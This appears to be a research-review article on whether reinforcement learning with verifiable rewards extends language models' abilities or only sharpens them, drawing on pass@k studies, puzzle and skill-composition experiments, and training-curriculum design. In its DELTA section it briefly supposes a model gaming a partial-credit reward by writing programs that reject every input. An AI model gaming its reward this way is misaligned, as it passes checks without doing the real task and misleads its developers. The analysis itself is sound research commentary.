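Between steps 50 and 275, the share of solutions that the model found fell by two thirds. It also failed to solve any puzzle at step 275 that it had missed at step 50. (Zhou and Li describe the rise in pass@1 over this period as more than fiftyfold, but their own scores make it less than sixfold.)

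Compared with the raw base model, however, the final model solved more puzzles within 256 attempts (38.5% against 22.8%). Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so much of the early improvement probably came from better formatting. Whether the run appears to extend or narrow the model's abilities therefore depends on which checkpoint the final model is compared with.

The narrowing happened mostly at the start of solutions. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their solver and measured how probable the model found them early and late in training. Tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less probable on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less probable. The model also used 28 openings at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. It could still complete these solutions when Zhou and Li supplied the first number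 and operation. The later checkpoint did so 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier one.

Late in training, asking the model for a different method barely helped. Mixing the weights of some later layers with their values from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This suggests that training made other methods less likely without erasing them.

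Some larger models show a similar pattern on ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 37.9% to 51.0% but barely changed its pass@64, which went from 75.4% to 76.0%. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. In OLMo-3 7B, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, that entropy fell by only about 10%, and pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8%. Evidently, RLVR does not always cause a loss of variety. However, the rise in pass@64 does not establish that the model gained new abilities, because a base model may need hundreds of attempts to match the trained one.

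### Evidence from a model's weights and activations

If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, a model's internal processing should change little. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such changes across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the faulty solutions from the correct ones. For one type of error, the probes' accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That variation was within the margin of error, and results for two other types of error were equally flat. Similar probes could tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations at the final answer, but could barely do so using activations at the reasoning steps.

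This is only weak support for sharpening. Bangera and Gupta never measured the model before training, because their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR. From that checkpoint, accuracy on grade-school problems rose 3.3 points to 61.3%, so there was little internal change to find. Detecting a planted arithmetic error also doesn't test whether a model can plan a solution. Coverage did not shrink in this run, as pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 128.

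An experiment in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives sharpening better support. Gan and Isola created up to 5,000 copies of a language model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and scored every copy on a small set of training problems. They then chose each test answer by a vote among the best 50 copies. With the same amount of training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, in tasks that included mathematics, programming and chemistry.

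Random noise contains no information about the task, so the method learns only from the choice of copies. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of plain text. That seems far too little to specify a new way of reasoning, so the pretrained weights must already have held nearly everything the improvement needed. The method achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining.

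The headline comparison favors the random method, because 50 copies voted on each answer while the PPO and GRPO models answered once. Gan and Isola report that voting also improves the PPO and GRPO models, raising them to about 79% on Countdown. On grade-school problems, the random method gained 19.0 points by putting answers that were already right into the required format and 12.3 points by correcting wrong answers, though some of the 12.3 may come from the voting.

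The experiment shows that a model can make typical post-training gains easily, but not that RLVR can do no more. DeepSeek's run checked 512 rollouts in each of 10,400 steps, for up to about five million bits of feedback. Gan and Isola leave open how far beyond the base model's abilities their method could go, and its gains levelled off as they added more copies.

### Are the base model's successes lucky?

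Most of the mathematics results above count a right final answer as a solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models seem to catch up because more attempts bring more lucky guesses. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, are correct. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts (K) up to 1,024.

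There were too many solutions for people to read, so another language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. A judge's mistakes add up over many attempts. If it wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions, then 100 flawed solutions with right answers have a 63% chance of getting at least one approval. Wrong approvals would help whichever model guesses more, presumably the base model, so they cannot explain the result. The result could be explained if the judge wrongly rejected sound solutions from the base model. Wen and colleagues treat incomplete reasoning as incorrect, so a judge that requires every step in writing may reject solutions that are short but valid. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this same base model wrote 1,426 tokens per response on average, compared with 4,989 for the trained model.

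Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason soundly and 90% of those get the right answer, while flawed reasoning succeeds 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so sound rollouts have an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. The proof assumes only that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, and that the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. The theorem explains why sound reasoning becomes more common in training, but the sharpening view predicts the same result, and the theorem does not apply to a problem that the model always fails.

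Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck. They checked the base model's rare successes by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of them. The trained model did no better, with sound reasoning on 23 of 25 grade-school problems and four of six AIME problems. The researchers also removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without writing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same.

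The programming results are harder to dismiss, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there. Wu and colleagues counted 24 gains and 43 losses in total across ProRL, AceReason-Nemotron 7B and Skywork-OR1 on two editions of LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues point to another study in which a trained model kept its lead on the newer edition, so the crossover may not be universal in programming either. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, perhaps by enough to decide which model leads on a benchmark like AIME, but they cannot explain the same pattern in programming.

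### Distillation as a contrast

Pass@k at large k can show when training has extended the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, one through RLVR and the other through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, in this case DeepSeek-R1's. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the base model across the whole range of k, while the RLVR model followed the usual pattern of leading the base model at small k and falling behind it at large k.

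Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RLVR model solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RLVR model 55.2%. The order was the same at 256 attempts on a larger set of Olympiad problems. On AIME 2024, the RLVR model beat both others, but by only one problem.

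The difference arises because fine-tuning can make a written solution more probable however unlikely the model was to produce it, whereas RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only after the model samples it. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the solver found 71% of all solutions to new puzzles. A GRPO-trained model found 27%, although its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat higher. Fine-tuning on eight solutions per training puzzle instead of one raised the share of solutions found from 47% to 77%.

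But distillation needs a teacher that can already solve the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RLVR. So the solutions that extended the smaller model's reach came partly from the same kind of training.

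## When has it produced abilities the starting model lacked?

The best evidence that RLVR can teach a model new abilities comes from tasks that researchers invented to test this. A base model has usually read many problems like those on public benchmarks during pretraining and can often solve them within a few hundred attempts, which leaves RLVR little to add. With an invented task, researchers know much better what the model could do before RLVR.

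### A puzzle language that no model had seen

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such tasks called DELTA. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language. One type of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and directs the robot by that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject the rest. The language and the puzzles were new, so no model could have learned them in pretraining.

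Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. They tried three versions of the reward:

1. Plain GRPO gave a reward of 1 only to programs that passed every test. The model made no progress.
2. The second version rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. The average reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
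3. The third version used the partial reward as a warm-up and then switched to the strict one. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, an existing term for sudden improvement after long training with little visible progress. They saw it again with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the Qwen model on a second puzzle family, REGEX. The Qwen model's performance on REGEX collapsed when training continued.

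The warm-up works because partial credit can separate attempts that all fail. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, four pass 2 of 10 tests and the other four pass 4. Under the strict reward, all eight get 0, so every advantage is zero. Under the partial reward, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the better programs get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. The limit on zero-variance groups therefore still holds in DELTA, because the warm-up creates variance by using test results that a 0/1 reward discards. Partial credit can also mislead training by rewarding a program that rejects every robot, since that program passes every test in which rejection is the right answer. This may be one reason the second version stalled.

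Training on related puzzles could replace the partial reward. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns in the tape, but not after training on COMPR, which involves reading the tape as a number. On a harder family, PREPEND, even a warm-up with partial reward failed. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed them all.

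### How much the jump proves

A score of 0 out of 128 on one puzzle still allows a success rate of up to 2.3%, by the 95% limit given earlier. The evidence is stronger for the family as a whole. If all 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts each, the 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.023%. The stalled GRPO run made another 76,800 attempts in every 100 steps without progress, so correct programs must have been extremely rare before the warm-up.

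Correct programs may not have been so rare after it. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.01% would produce one about every 13 steps. Puzzles in the family share a method, so a success on one can help with the others. The run also went through its 742 puzzles about 29 times in 450 steps. That is about 466 attempts per puzzle, compared with roughly 26 in DeepSeek's run.

The sudden jump looks like a moment of discovery, but steady improvement could produce the same curve. The gradient of the success rate, p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋), is roughly proportional to p when p is small. A small step along the gradient raises p by an amount proportional to the gradient's squared length, and so to p². The number of steps needed to go from p₀ to p₁ is then proportional to

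1/p₀ − 1/p₁.

By this formula, p takes 9,900 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, and only about 100 more to reach 0.5. On a graph, the first stretch looks flat even though p grows a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that the difference between the score vectors keeps about the same length, and practical optimisers rescale their steps, so the real proportions will differ. Sun and colleagues may be right that the model finds the key strategy at the jump, but the success curve alone is not enough evidence for this.

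DELTA counts as extension at 128 attempts under the definition used here, but that doesn't show that the new skill is general. Sun and colleagues studied transfer mainly with a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so training used the strict reward from the start. Accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

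| Test problems | Programs correct after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems, such as those with both gravity and a moving container. Sun and colleagues suggest that code for separate physical effects is easy to merge. The periodic cases needed a different idea, which the model did not learn in training.

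### Prolonged training

In *ProRL* (May 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that RLVR extends a model's abilities if training continues for long enough. According to Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, the method starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model's responses varied. These include dynamic sampling and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. The researchers periodically reset that copy so that the penalty does not tie the model to its original behaviour for the whole run.

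The clearest gains are on logic puzzles that the base model finds hard. Wu and colleagues found three, including boxnet and a version of graph colouring, on which ProRL's model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another version of graph colouring, ProRL's model solved 96% of problems with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts, so sharpening explains the gain. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL's model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL's model solved 30% and the base model solved 40%, which is a loss of coverage.

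The second version of the model (v2) had a similar balance of gains and losses to the first. It solved 48 problems that the base model had missed and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the view that RLVR has more to add where the base model is weak. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, Wu and colleagues found that coverage rose at intermediate checkpoints and then fell below its starting level by the end of training.

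Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Yang divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from reaching an answer before the limit on response length.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once an answer is reached.
- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the starting model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems where the reverse happened.

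On four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points. For ProRL v2 on physics, the whole gain at the response length used in training came from finishing more often. A starting model that runs out of space may look unable to solve a problem, so a gain from finishing can be mistaken for a new ability. Across the 20 pairs of starting and RL-trained models, Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the starting models scored 44% at 4,000 tokens and 80% at 64,000, while the trained models scored 68% at 4,000.

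If a starting model fails a problem eight times, that is only weak evidence that the problem is out of its reach. Yang therefore checked, by resampling or by reading the solutions, 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Only about five of them (3.5%) still appeared to be beyond the starting model. This result is limited because the main physics set left out problems that a similar starting model never solved, though training also extended the model's reach only slightly on a set without this filter.

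*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar result in a smaller test on grade-school mathematics. When each version gave only its most probable answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL solved 29 problems that its base model missed. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain in formatting. Prolonged training therefore probably extends a model's abilities on some puzzles, but most of what it adds on mathematics and science benchmarks is not new ability.

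### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that benchmark averages hide new abilities because they mix problems of very different difficulty. They tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or duplicating every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

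In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model solved single-function problems with the definitions in view, and they then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model had to evaluate nested functions such as func_2(func_16(x)) from memory. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not seen in the second.

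| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training with RLVR on two-function problems also raised accuracy on problems with four nested functions from 1% to 15%. Accuracy roughly halved with each additional function, so the skill carried over to deeper problems but weakened quickly.

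Applying each function more reliably cannot explain the result. As the first row of the table shows, RLVR on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90% but hardly helped with nested ones. The model's errors also changed. Before RLVR, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. After RLVR on two-function problems, that error disappeared, and most failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

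Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on benchmarks. On harder problems, the gap widened. With five functions, the RLVR model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The gap would have shrunk if RLVR had only raised the odds of solutions the starting model could already find within 1,024 attempts.

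The skill even helped on Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After RLVR on nested string functions, with no RLVR on Countdown, it solved 35%. After RLVR on single string functions instead, it solved only about 20%. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

These results may partly reflect the recovery of an ability that the first stage of training had suppressed. That stage trained the model on about 116,000 answers to single-function problems, which may have taught it to treat every problem as if it had one function. Llama had surely seen nested function calls in pretraining, so RLVR may have partly restored its ability to handle them. The restored ability would be new compared with the model at the start of RLVR, but not compared with the original Llama.

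### Later tests of skill composition

Some researchers have repeated the result, and others have disputed it. Before Yuan and colleagues' experiments, *OMEGA* (2025) reported that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely taught models to combine them, even when accuracy on each skill was often above 69%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that included no combined problems, and their own single-function run failed the same way.

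*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the string task with a model already trained on worked examples with three functions. The model solved 4.8% of new four-function problems before RL, 14.8% after RL on single steps and 42.6% after RL on three-function problems. This confirms that training on combined problems matters. The paper also proves that RL makes a useful step more frequent if the model already takes that step in some rollouts and those rollouts succeed more often than the others. The proof gives no guarantee for steps the model never takes.

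In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers, then ran GRPO on problems that chained together three to five parts. RL produced large gains if the earlier fine-tuning included two-part chains, but none if it included only the separate parts. They say this negative result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

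Missing signal may be only part of the reason. Every answer is one of 11 symbols, so random guesses would be right 9% of the time, and 53% of groups of eight guesses would contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO would compute nonzero advantages for those groups, but they would reward lucky guesses and contain no information about how to chain the parts.

A second experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues gives stronger evidence against the extension view. In some problems the model had to calculate a result, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. One version of the model had learned to reason only forwards, another only backwards, and a third both ways. The figures are accuracy on long problems before and after GRPO.

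| Strategies learned beforehand | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

RL made the model much better at using strategies it already had, and taught the third version which strategy to apply. But neither single-strategy version did much better than guessing on problems that suited the other strategy. The runs used only 1,024 problems and at most 1,000 steps, so they don't rule out that a longer or more varied run would find the missing strategy.

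The experiments are fairly consistent with the idea that RLVR can strengthen composition only once the model sometimes succeeds at it. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so its training problems were within reach. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model started training on problems with three or more parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with RL directly on problems with four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on composed examples brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget of the direct run, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning.

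Once a model can combine skills, RL can extend that ability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained with RL on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with new structures. Some lopsided structures remained difficult.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give perhaps the strongest evidence that RL can produce new procedures. They pretrained a model on single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then used RL that rewarded only correct final answers. RL first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and to reuse such shortcuts on new problems. Fine-tuning only on the model's correct answers,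 with no explicit penalty for wrong attempts, produced many invalid shortcuts instead. This may help explain why that method did so badly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, and the shortcuts worked on a type of circuit that training had never required. GRPO may have built on occasional successes by the starting model, but it turned rare fragments into a method the model could apply elsewhere, rather than only making familiar solutions more frequent.

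### How did AI solve famous open problems in 2026?

AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which may seem odd if RLVR gets no signal from problems that a model always fails. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next day, the proof passed the checks described in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

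The limit applies to what a model can learn from attempts at a problem during training. It doesn't prevent the trained model from later solving a problem it never practised, so a model wouldn't need to have trained on the Riemann hypothesis to solve it. We can also infer little about a particular model's chance of solving an open problem with the right tools from the fact that no person has solved it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent systems combine large-scale pretraining, RL and more computation at the time of use. Any of these, or the tools, could therefore have contributed to a solution.

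**Stronger pretraining** can raise the success rate on a problem before RLVR begins. OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) records how well the company's base models predict its own code. METR used these data in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) to calculate that the prediction error, or loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A model released in November may therefore start RLVR from a much stronger base than one released in March. But nobody can convert a fall in loss on code directly into a success rate on a theorem or a puzzle. If the newer pretraining data included solutions written by earlier RLVR-trained models, the improvement would be partly due to RLVR.

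Search with a checker makes rare successes useful. If a model could prove a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) only about once in 10,000 attempts, the proof checker Lean would verify the correct proof when it appeared. A training run with 16 attempts per problem would almost always miss it. The search needs only one success, and the model doesn't have to learn anything from the failures.

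**Splitting a problem** improves the odds far more. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and the model proves each in half its attempts. The chance of proving all 100 in a single attempt is 0.5^100, or about one in 10^30. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model retries only those that fail, the whole proof takes about 200 lemma attempts on average. The hard part is then finding the right lemmas, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it helps prove the theorem.

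RLVR itself can make each step more reliable. If it raises the success rate on each lemma from 50% to 95%, the chance of completing 20 lemmas in a row rises from about one in a million to 36%. An evaluator who looked only at the whole problem would think the model had gained a new ability, although training had only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that reliable steps are not always enough, because the model must also know how to combine them.

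The public record supports some of this for the Riemann hypothesis. The original proof had 17 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens per line, that is 170 million tokens, far more than a model writes in one response, so the work must have been done in pieces. People also helped direct it. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean's check shows that the proof is correct however Claude found it, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining, RLVR and search. METR's analysis can't settle this either, because it covers OpenAI's models and Claude is Anthropic's.

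"ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment in this interactive reasoning test at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed in a statement quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, so the adapted set-up accounts for about 30 points without any change to the model.

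The scores of under 1% and 70.3% come from different models, so the rise combines the effects of better pretraining and everything OpenAI did afterwards, including any RLVR on similar puzzles. The low score in March also doesn't mean that correct solutions were out of reach in the sense used here, because a benchmark score doesn't show what a model could do in thousands of attempts. To isolate RLVR's effect, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it, with the same tools and many attempts. No such comparison appears to be public for the models behind either result.

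## How does the difficulty of the training problems decide what is learned?

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, so the choice of training problems largely determines what the model can learn from a run. (GRPO can also strengthen habits that the reward doesn't measure.) Developers usually choose problems by the model's success rate on them. Their methods differ in when they measure that rate and whether a rejected problem can return.

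| Method | Time of measurement | What it leaves out | Can a problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | every time a problem comes up | groups that are all right or all wrong | yes |
| Online band, such as 0.2 to 0.8 | every time a problem comes up | also groups with few successes or few failures | yes |
| Pre-filtering | once, before training | problems outside the chosen range | no |
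| Moving curriculum | repeatedly during training | problems outside the current range | yes |

### Dropping groups during training

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced dynamic sampling in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their algorithm samples 16 rollouts per problem and drops the problem for that step if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. It keeps drawing problems until it has 512 with mixed results. If 60% of problems were dropped, it would have to draw 1,280 to keep 512. In tests on Qwen2.5-32B, adding dynamic sampling after four other changes to GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The model also needed fewer training steps, which made up for the extra rollouts.

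*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers, so dynamic sampling usually drops the problem. But plain GRPO gets no signal from the dropped groups either, and the groups that do carry signal come in the same proportions under both methods. Dynamic sampling therefore speeds up learning from a mix of problems that was already biased. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more rollouts to correct this. With 128 rollouts, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers on the same problem rises to 72%.

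Some researchers go further and keep only problems whose success rate in the group falls in a middle band. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared several bands on Qwen2.5-3B, using 16 rollouts per problem. They measured average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Groups kept | Average accuracy |
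|---|---|
| all (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| all except those with no success | 24.9% |
| all except those with no failure | 24.2% |
| only mixed groups | 28.1% |
| success rate 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| success rate 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| success rate 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

(Bae and colleagues give 27.3% for mixed groups, but their five benchmark scores average 28.1%.)

The middle bands did best. On a 7B model, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 scored 41.8%, compared with 39.6% for plain GRPO. Some of these differences are probably noise. Dropping only the all-wrong groups or only the all-right groups lowered the score, but dropping both raised it. Neither kind gives GRPO a signal about correctness, but both could still produce updates here because the researchers also rewarded format and language.

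A band also discards groups that carry signal. If a problem has a success rate of 0.1, 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, but only 7% contain the four or more needed to pass a threshold of 0.2. The filter therefore removes most of the rare successes on hard problems, which are the ones that might bring new problems within reach. Bae and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy, so their results don't show whether the bands reduced coverage.

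Their theoretical argument for the middle has a flaw. They measure how much a problem can teach by the KL divergence between the initial policy and the ideal trained one. They state that this is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and this bound is highest at p = 0.5. But according to their own formula, the exact divergence is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

With β = 0.1, this quantity is 4.3 at p = 0.5, well below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At p = 0.1 it is 6.7, so by this measure the model can learn more from a fairly hard problem than from a medium one. A better reason to prefer medium problems is that the model learns faster from them, because the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient is largest at p = 0.5.

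### Filtering before training and moving the target

Pre-filtering saves rollouts because the training run never samples the rejected problems, but its difficulty measurements go out of date. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as 1 − p under the current policy, so the same problem can become easier as the model learns.

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time before training. A filter that samples eight rollouts has an 85% chance of getting no successes and deleting the problem. Training on other problems then raises the success rate to 30%. Eight rollouts would now include both successes and failures 94% of the time, but the problem is no longer in the training set. Dynamic sampling would probably have skipped the problem at first too, but would have used it on a later pass.

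Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of change in *ReSI-Math*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three problems, one after another, and tracked 28 candidate problems with 16 rollouts each. The number of problems the model failed on every rollout fell from 18 to 12, and the number of correct rollouts rose from 37 to 128 out of 448. Filtering out every all-wrong problem at the start would have removed at least six that the model could solve by the end. The number of problems it solved on every rollout rose from zero to four, and those four no longer gave a training signal.

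In the tests by Bae and colleagues, filtering the problems once with the starting model gave 26.3%, no better than plain GRPO, and filtering once with a larger outside model gave 28.4%. Filtering at every step, with the same 0.2 to 0.8 band of success rates, gave 29.8%. Filtering at every step also works as a curriculum without any planned order. The average success rate in the training batches stayed near 0.5 throughout, but the later batches were harder for the starting model.

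Other developers deliberately change the difficulty range during training. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a two-stage curriculum. The first stage used problems of moderate difficulty, and the second used problems that the model had failed in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Accuracy on AIME kept rising in the second stage, but levelled off in a comparison run that stayed with moderate problems. The comparison, which used a smaller model, measured average accuracy per attempt, so it is evidence that very hard problems can improve reliability, but not that they extend reach. The second stage included only problems with verified answers, a precaution that matters most for hard problems because a problem with a wrong answer key also looks hard.

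*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a curriculum that updates its difficulty grades with every new rollout. The initial grades combine pass@k tests on several models with ratings by experts. Luo and colleagues keep a running average of each problem's success rate, because a single group of eight or 16 rollouts gives a noisy estimate. They reduce the weight of successes on very easy and very hard problems without removing those problems.

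Harder ranges also leave less data. *QUBRIC* (2026) covers tasks that a judge grades against a list of criteria, so its rewards are less exact than a verifier's. Moving the difficulty range from 20–50% to 10–30% cut the training set from 8,000 examples to 3,500. Training on the harder range gave worse results on two of three tests, but either the difficulty or the smaller dataset could be the reason.

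### The edge of competence

Most of these comparisons measured accuracy per attempt. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how difficulty affects coverage. They trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. They measured each problem's difficulty by its number of operations.

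Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. (An appendix gives the first range as 8 to 10.) A program compared every step of each solution with the correct steps, so a correct final answer with wrong steps did not count.

| Test problems | Starting model, 128 attempts | Effect of GRPO |
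|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | solved nearly all | pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not, whatever the training range |
| 11 to 14 operations | solved some | pass@128 rose after training on 11 to 14 |
| 15 to 20 operations | solved almost none | pass@128 rose after training on 11 to 14 |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. The average reward rose steadily during training on the 9-to-12 and 11-to-14 ranges. It levelled off on the easiest range, where the model had little left to learn, and on the hardest, where it rarely succeeded.

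Zhang and colleagues use the term "edge of competence" for problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts. They recommend choosing training problems from this range and retesting problems as the model improves, because some that were too hard will move into the range.

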